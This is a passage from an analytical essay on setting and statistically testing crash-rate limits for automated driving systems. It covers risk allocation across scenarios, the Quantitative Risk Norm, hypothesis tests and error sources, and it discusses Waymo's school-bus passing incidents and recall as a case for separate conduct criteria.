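Rare scenarios make the problem worse, because crashes in a scenario that occurs less often than λ can't exceed the limit. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. If λ is 10⁻⁷ per hour, an ADS could crash every time this happens and still meet the limit. It could do the same in 1,000 equally rare scenarios and have 6 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour in total, which is 60 times λ.

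Warg and colleagues find a similar flaw in ISO 26262, which gives each safety requirement an integrity level from A to D. Engineers can break a level A requirement down into requirements on thousands of software elements, each of which inherits level A. The overall requirement keeps its rating although it now has thousands of possible causes of failure. The standard relies on designs being simple enough that this doesn't matter, which may not hold for an ADS.

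### Sharing out one total

The remedy is to set λ for all driving and give each scenario a share. If scenario j has a share aⱼ, and the shares add up to 1, the limit during the scenario is

lⱼ = aⱼλ/eⱼ.

A tester who splits cut-ins into left and right also has to split the share of the limit assigned to cut-ins, so the total stays at λ however many scenarios are listed.

The table divides a total of 10⁻⁷ in three ways. The last column assumes that 10%, 20%, 50% and 20% of comparable human crashes happen in the four scenarios, in that order.

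| Scenario | Share of driving time | Limit with equal shares | Limit with shares by time | Limit with shares by human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 70% | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Following traffic | 20% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Junctions | 9% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cut-ins | 1% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Equal shares are simple, but they still give people a reason to argue about the list of scenarios. Splitting cut-ins into two scenarios, for example, raises their share of the total from 25% (one of four) to 40% (two of five) and reduces the share of the other three. Dividing the limit by time spent in each scenario requires the vehicle to be as safe per hour at junctions as on an open road, which may not be achievable. Dividing it by human crashes allows more risk where people find driving difficult, and seems the best starting point.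 It may allow too much risk where people crash for reasons that don't apply to software, such as falling asleep on an empty road.

BMW treats the shares as provisional. Engineers reserve part of the total allowed risk for each hazard at the start of a project, and may shift it between scenarios once they know how the system performs, as long as the sum over all scenarios meets the limit. If the system doesn't react to the falling tree and the chance of severe injury is 10%, the scenario contributes 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.4% of the human rate for severe injuries or worse in BMW's example. Werling and colleagues accept that risk without any safety measure, but still subtract it from the total.

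If only the sum matters, however, a vehicle can perform very badly in one scenario and make up for it in others. Warg and colleagues raise an ethical version of this problem. Hardly anyone would accept a design in which all the deaths were children because children were harder to avoid, even if total deaths were low compared with human driving. A regulator could make the total binding and add a cap, such as allowing no scenario to use more than half of it. A developer might get around the cap by splitting a scenario, but would still have to meet the total.

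The list also needs a share for situations it doesn't include. Werling and colleagues know of no method of finding hazards that can be considered complete, and Warg and colleagues call the number of relevant situations virtually infinite. Without such a share, a crash in an unlisted situation wouldn't count against any limit. An event that fits two scenarios, such as a cut-in at a junction, should count in only one of them, or the sum will be too high.

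Each severity threshold needs its own set of shares, and within each scenario the limits must again not rise with severity. For example, if BMW's human rates are the totals, and cut-ins get 10% of the total for light injuries or worse and 80% of the total for severe injuries or worse, their limits are 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The second limit is redundant for cut-ins because it is higher than the first, even though the total for severe injuries or worse is lower than the total for light injuries or worse.

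### The Quantitative Risk Norm

Warg and colleagues divide the total tolerable risk by what happens rather than by the situation in which it happens, so they don't need an endless list of situations. Their *Quantitative Risk Norm* sets a maximum frequency for consequences at each level of severity, and engineers derive the vehicle's safety requirements from these limits.

Engineers first define *consequence classes* and give each one a limit. Warg and colleagues illustrate this with three classes for injuries and three for "quality", meaning unwanted events that injure nobody, such as a dented bumper or a manoeuvre that forces someone else to take emergency action.

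Next, the engineers sort all possible incidents into *incident types*, with each incident belonging to exactly one type. Most types specify the kind of road user involved and a range of impact speeds, or a range of distances and speeds if there is no contact. Other types cover incidents that the ADS causes between other road users. Unlike a list of traffic situations, this list can be complete by definition. Separating collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h is probably too fine a distinction, but a boundary at 10 km/h makes sense if serious injuries become much more likely above it. The types also have to be useful to designers. A separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia would be pointless because no sensor can detect the condition.

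The engineers then estimate what proportion of each type ends in each consequence class, and choose a maximum frequency for each type. For every class, the contributions from all the types must add up to less than the limit:

f(class j, type 1) + f(class j, type 2) + … < limit for class j.

Finally, each type's maximum frequency becomes a *safety goal*, a top-level requirement for the design.

The paper's worked example concerns vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. Type I₁ is a near miss in which the vehicle approaches at more than 10 km/h when it is less than 1 metre away. Type I₂ is a collision at less than 10 km/h, and I₃ is a collision at between 10 and 70 km/h. A vehicle that can go faster than 70 km/h would need another type. The table's 70%/30% split for slow collisions comes from Warg and colleagues, and its other numbers are illustrative.

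| | Maximum per hour | Light injury | Moderate injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I₂, below 10 km/h | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 70%: 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 30%: 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | None |
| I₃, 10 to 70 km/h | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 20%: 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 60%: 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 20%: 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sum | | 3.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.74 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Class limit | | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The safety goal for I₂ is then to have fewer than 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour with vulnerable road users at speeds under 10 km/h. These two types leave only 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for all other types, including all collisions with cars. If that isn't enough, the engineers can halve the maximum for I₃, which frees another 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour but makes the goal for I₃ twice as strict.

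Splitting a type in two can't loosen the norm, because both halves still count towards the same class limits. Engineers also don't need exposure figures to write the goals, but they still have to analyse scenarios later to design and test a vehicle that meets those goals.

### Exclusive classes in the norm

An example from Warg and colleagues implies that a consequence class excludes worse outcomes, though they don't state this. They assign 70% of slow collisions to light injuries and 30% to moderate ones. If the light class meant "light or worse", it would receive 100%. They also require each incident to fall into only one incident type.

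An assessor who used the safety goals to pass or fail a vehicle would therefore be applying a type criterion. In 100 million hours, the goals in the table require fewer than 50 slow collisions and fewer than 4 fast ones. A vehicle with 51 slow collisions and no fast ones fails. If two of the 51 had happened at 12 km/h instead of 9 km/h, the vehicle would have 49 slow collisions and 2 fast ones, and would pass. Similarly, if the vehicle had hit the pedestrian in a near miss, the event would no longer count toward I₁.

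Warg and colleagues wrote the norm for engineers who set targets during design. The flaw matters less in that setting, because an engineer who has to meet every target gains little from making collisions faster. But the flaw becomes a loophole when a regulator compares the same targets with recorded events.

The norm is easy to repair because the summation works just as well with cumulative classes. Of the slow collisions, 100% then count towards "light or worse" and 30% towards "moderate or worse". For fast collisions, the shares for the three levels are 100%, 80% and 20%. The sums become 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, 1.82 × 10⁻⁷ and 8.0 × 10⁻⁹. Adding the old class limits cumulatively gives new limits of 1.21 × 10⁻⁶, 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, so the design still meets all three.

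The safety goals need the same change. One goal would limit collisions with vulnerable road users at any speed to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and another would limit those at 10 km/h or more to 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A vehicle with 55 of these collisions in 100 million hours, all below 10 km/h, would exceed the first goal's limit of 54, and would still exceed it if some of the collisions had been faster. The near-miss goal would cover near misses and all contacts together. Engineers can keep the mutually exclusive incident types for estimating injuries, where counting an incident twice would distort the sums.

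## Testing whether the limits are met

Comparing a count of events with its limit isn't enough, because counts vary by chance. A vehicle that averages one serious injury per million hours will have none in about 37% of million-hour periods, and two or more in about 26%. Statistical tests allow for this variation, but the regulator first has to decide what happens when there is too little evidence to tell whether the vehicle meets the limit.

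### Who bears the doubt

Myers and Saigol describe two hypotheses that a tester can try to reject. Hₐ is that severe outcomes occur at or above the tolerable rate, so rejecting it shows that the vehicle is safer than the minimum. H_b is that they occur at or below the tolerable rate, so rejecting it shows that the vehicle doesn't meet the standard. For either hypothesis, the tester calculates P, the probability that a vehicle exactly at the limit would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. A common rule is to reject the hypothesis if P is 5% or less.

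If the developer has to disprove Hₐ, that the vehicle exceeds the limit, the vehicle stays off the road until there is enough evidence. If the regulator has to disprove H_b, that the vehicle meets the limit, an untested vehicle passes, and the public bears the risk that it is unsafe. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷ events per run and a vehicle has five times that rate. Under the second rule, two events in a million runs would be enough to fail the vehicle, but it has a 91% chance of having fewer. In 10 million runs, four events would be enough, and the chance of having fewer falls to about 27%. A developer with doubts about its vehicle would therefore test as little as possible.

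*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) bases its standard test on Hₐ. Hₐ seems the right default for approval. H_b is better suited to withdrawing an approval, where the regulator has to show that a vehicle already on the road is too dangerous.

### Ten million runs

Myers and Saigol illustrate the difference with a scenario that occurs on most journeys and a limit of 10⁻⁷ high-severity outcomes per run. They base the limit on an estimate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ fatal vehicle crashes per hour driven in the UK. A vehicle exactly at the limit has an average of one high-severity outcome in 10 million runs. If outcomes are independent and the rate is constant, the number of outcomes follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k outcomes is e^(−m) · m^k / k!, where m is the average number.

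With no severe outcomes in 10 million runs, P is e⁻¹ = 0.37 under Hₐ, so even that result doesn't show that the vehicle meets the limit. With two, P under H_b is the probability of two or more, which is 0.26. Myers and Saigol give 0.18, which is the probability of exactly two. For three or more the probability is 0.08, and for four or more it is 0.02. The tester therefore can't reject either hypothesis with 0 to 3 severe outcomes, not 0 to 2 as Myers and Saigol state. The correction strengthens their point that a tester can conclude very little from 10 million runs.

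To reject Hₐ and pass the vehicle, a tester needs −ln(α)/l runs without a severe outcome, where α is the accepted chance of wrongly passing a vehicle at the limit and l is the limit per run. For α = 0.05 and l = 10⁻⁷, this is about 30 million runs. Allowing one severe outcome raises the number to about 47 million, and allowing two raises it to about 63 million.

| Runs | Meets the limit | Undecided | Breaks the limit |
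|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | No result is enough | 0 to 3 events | 4 or more |
| 30 million | 0 events | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 100 million | 0 to 4 events | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |

The shortest possible test, which requires 30 million runs without an event, often fails vehicles that meet the limit. A vehicle with half the permitted rate averages 1.5 events in that many runs and has only a 22% chance of having none. To raise its chance of passing to about 80%, the tester would have to plan for about 194 million runs and allow up to 12 events.

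Lowering the required confidence shortens the test. Ten million clean runs give 63% confidence, and 99% confidence takes 4.6 times as many. Betschinske and colleagues use the factor of 4.6 for going from 67% confidence, the level in an ISO 21448 example, to 99%, but from 67% the factor would be about 4.2. They add that lowering the confidence level without a good reason could look like negligence.

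Simulators can do 30 million runs, but the result is only as good as the simulator. Showing on the road that a limit of 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour is met would require 30 million hours without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles running ten hours a day would need more than eight years to do this. Werling and colleagues call trying to prove safety only by driving the "Approval Trap".

### Retests and extensions

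The 5% figure holds only if the tester fixes the length of the test and the permitted number of events in advance. If a tester plans 30 million runs but is willing to extend to 47 million after one event, and to pass the vehicle if there isn't a second, a vehicle exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing. If the tester is also willing to extend to 63 million runs after a second event, the chance rises to 9.4%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extensions. After a failed test, the developer may have to modify the system and start a new test.

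But each new test is also another chance to pass by luck. If a developer makes nine changes that have no effect on safety and tests each version from scratch, a vehicle exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of the ten tests. A regulator could require developers to register every test before it starts, so that failed attempts are visible.

*Sequential testing* lets the tester check the results continuously and stop once they favour one hypothesis strongly enough. Betschinske and colleagues see its main benefit as not having to restart the test after an event. It rarely reduces the minimum test length. With α at 1%, it can do so only if the tester accepts a chance of about 92% or more of rejecting a vehicle that should pass.

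All these calculations assume that events are independent. If one badly marked junction causes five collisions in a week, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

### Several thresholds at once

A threshold criterion requires a test at each severity threshold. Suppose the limits are again 100 margin violations or worse, 10 contacts or worse and 1 serious injury per million hours. A vehicle that breaks any of these limits should fail. To pass by mistake, it has to pass the test at the threshold where it breaks the limit, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The other two tests can only lower that chance, so a tester who requires a pass at every threshold doesn't need to correct for doing several tests.

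Failing a vehicle for exceeding the limit at any one threshold does need a correction. A vehicle exactly at all three limits has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, so its chance of at least one can be as high as 15%. With three thresholds in each of 20 scenarios, there are 60 tests, and that chance would be about 95% if the tests were independent. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With three tests, the allowed chance of a false alarm on each falls to 1.7%, and in the example of 10 million runs it would take five severe outcomes to fail the vehicle instead of four.

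Requiring a vehicle to pass the test at every threshold needs no correction for multiple testing, but each extra threshold makes a vehicle that meets the limits more likely to fail by bad luck. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of three tests, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all three is 51%. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because the nested counts share events and tend to rise and fall together.

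### Why lower thresholds give evidence sooner

The amount of driving a test requires is inversely proportional to the limit, so the test at the lowest severity threshold, where the limit is highest, gives a result first. A vehicle whose true rate is half the limit has about an 80% chance of passing if it drives the amount shown in the last column of the table.

| Threshold | Limit per million hours | Hours needed with no events | Hours needed if the plan allows 12 events |
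|---|---|---|---|
| Margin violations or worse | 100 | 30,000 | 194,000 |
| Contacts or worse | 10 | 300,000 | 1.94 million |
| Serious injuries | 1 | 3 million | 19.4 million |

Counting margin violations also helps testers detect unsafe vehicles sooner. In 50,000 hours, the limit allows five events that are margin violations or worse, and ten would be enough to reject H_b, with P = 0.03. Getting equally strong evidence about serious injuries would take 5 million hours.

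In Atlanta, for example, Waymo's cars had no crashes with a serious or fatal injury by the time of a mid-2026 update. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. Cars exactly as dangerous as those drivers would still have had a 30% chance of having none. Two other crash measures already showed a statistically significant difference.

Early evidence, however, is about less severe outcomes. Waymo (2025) narrowed its public safety figures to injuries and airbag deployments because these measure safety directly. Even with 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, the company had too little data to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Grouping fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes at least gives a count large enough to test.

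### Inferring serious outcomes from minor ones

Myers and Saigol argue for relying on less serious outcomes when serious ones are too rare to measure. They base this on a common principle in workplace safety, that the rate of minor accidents correlates with the rate of major ones.

Minor events are a useful warning as long as they correlate with serious injuries. To show that a vehicle meets a limit on serious injuries, the tester also needs to know the ratio of serious injuries to contacts. If at most 1 in 20 contacts causes a serious injury, a vehicle with fewer than 20 contacts per million hours causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours. The tester can show this with 150,000 hours without a contact, instead of 3 million hours without a serious injury.

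But estimating the ratio of serious injuries to contacts from the vehicle's own record takes about as much driving as the direct test. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 20 contacts causes a serious injury takes 59 contacts without one, or 2.95 million hours of driving at 20 contacts per million hours. Using the ratio therefore saves driving time only if it comes from another source, such as human drivers, an earlier version of the vehicle or an injury model.

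The proportion of human drivers' injury crashes that cause serious injury or worse is a poor guide to the proportion for automated cars. Over the 271 million miles, Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. Clubic reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply that about 3 of the Waymo cars' 185 injury crashes (2%) caused serious injury or worse, compared with about 58 of 1,026 (6%) for human drivers.

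| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,025 | About 185 |
| Serious injury or worse | About 58 | About 3 |
| Share that are serious | 1 in 18 | 1 in 62 |

If Waymo's 185 injury crashes had been serious as often as human drivers' are, about 10 would have been serious instead of 3. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Waymo produced these figures itself, but a smaller independent study also favors Waymo. In that study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, while Clubic puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%.

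One reason is that automated vehicles have a different mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that when the rate of one type of crash falls by more than the overall rate, that type becomes a smaller share of all crashes. According to Clubic, Waymo's injury crashes are down by 96% at junctions but by only 82% when a motorcyclist is involved. Since a motorcyclist is more likely than a car passenger to suffer a serious injury, changes in the mix also change the ratio.

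Some evidence also supports Reed's point that accidents of different severity can have different causes. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) uses a machine-learning model to predict injuries in ADS crashes. The strongest predictors of a minor injury were how the two parties were moving and who or what the vehicle collided with. Crashes without injuries showed a different pattern, which suggests that they are not simply milder versions of crashes that injure someone.

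In Waymo's case, relying on the human ratio would have overstated the danger, which is the safer mistake. In another case, it could as easily understate the danger. Suppose a developer halves a vehicle's contacts by preventing scrapes in car parks, while serious crashes continue as before. The inferred rate of serious injuries would also halve, although the actual rate would be unchanged.

The ratio should be steadier within one functional scenario and one software version, where speeds and the kinds of road user involved vary less. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) defines a near miss as a scenario in which mainly chance, rather than anyone's control, prevented an accident. To check the ratio, researchers can vary recorded near misses at random in simulation and count the crashes. The result should roughly match real accident statistics. If it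 doesn't, either the simulation or the choice of near misses is wrong.

A vehicle that exceeds the limit on margin violations or worse has therefore failed, regardless of the ratio of minor to serious events. Meeting that limit is only weak evidence that the vehicle also meets the limit on serious injuries, which still has to be shown separately.

### Small errors in severity

Every test so far assumes that each event is in the right class. A classification error that hardly matters for common events can decide the result for rare ones.

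Suppose a vehicle has 10,000 light contacts and no severe collisions in 10 million simulated runs. If the injury model wrongly rates 0.1% of the light contacts as severe, the tester counts 10 severe collisions. That is a rate of 10⁻⁶ per run, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁷, so the vehicle fails even though it had no severe collisions. The count of events at or above light contact is still 10,000, because it includes the misrated contacts whichever class they are put in.

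The expected rate on record is

recorded rate = (1 − u) · s + f · q,

where s is the true rate of severe events, u is the share of these that the assessor rates too low, q is the rate of milder events and f is the share of those that the assessor rates too high. Because q is so much larger than s, even a tiny f can swamp the true figure. To keep the second term below a tenth of the limit in this example, f has to be below 1 in 100,000. Checking every event in the highest classes by hand is a practical solution, since there are few of them.

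Underrating distorts the estimated rate less. If u is 20%, the count is 20% too low. But the shortest test requires zero recorded severe events, so underrating a single one can turn an undecided result into a pass. A vehicle exactly at the limit averages three severe events in 30 million runs. If the assessor underrates one in five, the recorded average falls to 2.4, and the chance of recording none rises from 5% to 9%. Bringing that chance back to 5% takes 37.5 million runs (30 million divided by 0.8).

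Independent classification removes the developer's incentive to underrate events, but honest assessors can still make mistakes, and recorded injuries may not reflect how dangerous a crash was. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo car on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain and declined to go to hospital. An injury scale would class this crash as minor, though a slightly different fall might have killed them both. With only three serious crashes on record, one more would raise the rate by a third.

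### Reducing the driving required

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to shorten road tests. None is widely accepted, and none can fully replace driving on real roads. The most useful ones add knowledge about how failures happen, so their results depend on that knowledge being correct.

ISO 21448 suggests working back from harm to behaviour, as BMW does when it sets the permitted failure rate for a scenario. Suppose braking for no reason may cause at most 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour. If another car is close behind in 20% of cases, fails to avoid a collision in 5% of those, and 1% of the collisions cause a severe injury, then one false braking in 10,000 leads to a severe injury. The vehicle may therefore brake falsely once in 1,000 hours. Testers can check this with 3,000 hours free of false braking, instead of 30 million hours free of severe injuries.

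*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) identifies three faults in the standard's example. The example makes each probability depend only on the previous step, when it should depend on all the earlier ones. It does not add up the contributions of different behaviours that can lead to the same injury. It also does not account for how the probabilities vary with the vehicle. If the vehicle in the example brakes falsely mainly in dense traffic, another car may be close behind in 80% of cases, and the true risk is then four times the limit. The paper's own formula adds up the contributions separately for each exact severity level, so a drafter using a threshold criterion would need to change it to cover that level or worse.

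Redundancy can cut the required test driving much further. Werling and colleagues consider a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the sensors' failure probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Getting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

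The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If thick fog blinds two of them at once in 1 encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate is about ten times the estimate. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 encounters includes such fog.

*Extreme value analysis* uses the whole range of safety margins to estimate how often the margin reaches zero. Suppose a vehicle's time-to-collision falls below 1.5 seconds 1,000 times in 10,000 hours, below 1 second 100 times and below 0.5 seconds 10 times. If the pattern continues, about one collision would occur in those 10,000 hours. Betschinske and colleagues report that when studies applied this approach to human driving, their estimates matched accident statistics with much less data than a conventional test needs, although the estimates depended heavily on the chosen measure. The method could also miss the risk from a vehicle that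 keeps good margins to everything it detects but occasionally fails to detect something.

*Importance sampling* tests dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic, then weights the results to correct for it. If hard cut-ins make up 1% of cut-ins in traffic but 50% of those tested, each collision in a hard cut-in counts as a fiftieth of a collision. Without that weighting, the sample would break Myers and Saigol's rule that runs within a functional scenario must reflect real traffic. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied importance sampling to road tests, where a route has far more variables than a simulated cut-in.

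*Bayesian* methods combine the test data with a starting assumption about the vehicle, called a *prior*. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires the same 30 million clean runs as before. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near zero, requires only 19 million for the same vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior until there is an agreed way of turning past experience into a prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) adds that many statistical methods need a fully specified prior, detailed logs or a validated simulation. It looks for cautious claims that an assessor can still make when the logs are coarse.

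Two recent methods reduce the number of test cases by assuming that a vehicle behaves similarly in similar situations. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), each case the vehicle passes raises confidence that it would pass similar cases, but harder cases cover fewer similar ones. The method calculates the smallest number of cases needed to reach a target confidence, provided the vehicle passes them all. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) selects the most critical cases that a vehicle can still handle safely, and assumes that a vehicle that passes them will behave consistently in easier ones.

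Both methods test whether a vehicle can handle a range of situations, so they suit Myers and Saigol's prescriptive rule better than a limit on a rate. Both also assume that a vehicle's behaviour changes smoothly between neighbouring test cases, which is uncertain for learned software. A vehicle might brake correctly for a car that cuts in at 12 metres and at 13 metres, but misread the scene at 12.5. Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that the change is not always smooth, and a survey that found no method for guaranteeing that it is.

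## Failures that need a criterion of their own

An ADS can meet the limit at every severity threshold and still drive in a way that a regulator shouldn't accept. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents. If no child is close when a car passes, no safety margin falls below its minimum either, so the event isn't counted at any threshold.

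To limit events like these, a regulator needs a criterion for that type of failure, even though limits by type made it possible to meet the criteria by colliding. Such a limit is harder to justify for Waymo's cars, because their injury record is much better than that of human drivers.

### What happened at the buses

Waymo explains the fault in its software recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then carried on before the stop arm had retracted.

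Waymo's engineers found out in October why its cars were illegally passing school buses, and the company finished updating the cars' software on 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

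The incidents continued. Austin ISD, the city's school district, told Waymo in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that it had counted 19 since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January 2026 and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine incidents since May 2025.

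At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

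Regulators acted without waiting for an injury. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report of one incident (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it was examining the system's ability to follow school-bus laws. The NTSB began a separate investigation in January, although it can only make recommendations, as Lung and Carlson point out in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026).

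On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. NHTSA did not say how many incidents there were in total. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

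### Conduct that is unacceptable without an injury

The rule that traffic must stop for a stopped school bus protects children partly because they can rely on it. A child can cross in front of the bus because all the traffic has to wait, whether or not each driver has seen the child. If each car instead decides whether anyone is in danger, the child loses that protection, even when the cars decide correctly.

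Waymo says in the recall report that the sensors for detecting pedestrians were fully functional while its cars passed the buses. But even working sensors can't detect a child hidden behind a bus. On 23 January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. According to Waymo's statement, which Blad quotes, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. It still hit her, and she had minor injuries.

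People who judge by outcome have a serious reply. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, that there had been no collisions in the Austin incidents and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers in Austin had improperly passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year. The school district had asked Waymo to stop running at pick-up and drop-off times. If Waymo had agreed, human drivers would have made some of those trips, and some of them would have passed buses too.

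Both parts of Peña's argument are weaker than they look. At 1.5 incidents a week, Waymo's cars would pass about 54 stopped buses in a 36-week school year, or 0.5% of 10,000. They therefore did better than human drivers only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and Peña didn't give that share. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence, because even if one passing in 20 led to a collision, there would be a 31% chance of no collisions in 23 passings.

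A violation by software also has wider consequences than one by a person, because every vehicle running that software can have the same fault. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles it recalled over passing stopped school buses had the fault.

The comparison with human drivers is a good reason not to take a whole fleet off the road over a few violations, but it doesn't justify leaving the violations unlimited. Waymo seems to have reached a similar view, since its Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided on a recall. In Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, Peña says the company is proud of its low rate of pedestrian injuries but has to recognise "when our behavior should be better".

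The Santa Monica collision raises the same question about conduct. Waymo says its model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison appears to take the approach speed of 17 mph as given, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared. In the investigation it opened in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is also examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at busy times, including whether they obey speed limits.

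### Harm that appears too late

Suppose one passing in 1,000 ends with a car hitting a child. At 1.5 passings a week, the first such collision in Austin would happen after an average of 667 school weeks, or more than 18 school years. Counting passings would reveal the problem within a month.

The Department for Transport notes in its consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles that casualty figures are a lagging measure, so a minister won't know them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. Most respondents who discussed incident reporting in the department's earlier call for evidence wanted companies to report near misses, according to its summary of the responses.

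Low severity thresholds already provide earlier evidence, so the delay alone doesn't justify a separate criterion for one type of failure. But a near-miss count leaves out cases where a vehicle illegally passes a school bus with nobody close by. A drafter could put rule breaches in the lowest severity class, but passing a school bus would then count much the same as following a van a little too closely. Under the earlier limit of 100 events in a million hours, a vehicle with 40 other events could illegally pass school buses 60 times.

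### Requirements that engineers can trace

A limit on a specific failure also helps engineers find its cause. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing an increase in one kind of event, cars passing buses that had their stop arms out. They would have learned much less from seeing all margin violations rise from 60 to 65. The incident types in the Quantitative Risk Norm have a similar purpose.

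Engineers can derive such targets from outcome limits, as BMW does, so most of the targets probably don't need to be conditions of approval. If a regulator adopted hundreds of them, it would have to revise its rules whenever the software changed, and many good vehicles would fail at least one target by chance.

Where the regulator does adopt a separate criterion for a failure, it should define the failure by what the vehicle does rather than by which component failed. A limit on passing stopped school buses would have covered both the fault of September 2025 and the remote assistant's mistake in January, while a limit on prediction software errors would have covered only the first.

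Two limits on conduct can also conflict. If a regulator limits how often an ADS blocks a bus, a car that wrongly classifies itself as blocking a school bus can improve its score by driving past instead of waiting for the bus's signals. The drafter should exclude time spent waiting for those signals from the blocking count, so that obeying them never counts as blocking.

### Harm moved onto pedestrians and cyclists

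Total harm can fall while harm to one group rises. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers injure 900 people in cars and 100 pedestrians, while an ADS injures 400 and 150.

| People injured | Human drivers | ADS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cars | 900 | 400 | −56% |
| Pedestrians | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| All | 1,000 | 550 | −45% |

If the mix of severities stays the same, this vehicle is safer than human drivers at every threshold. A developer could produce this result unintentionally, for example by making the software brake less readily for objects it can't identify. The vehicle would then have fewer rear-end collisions but hit more pedestrians.

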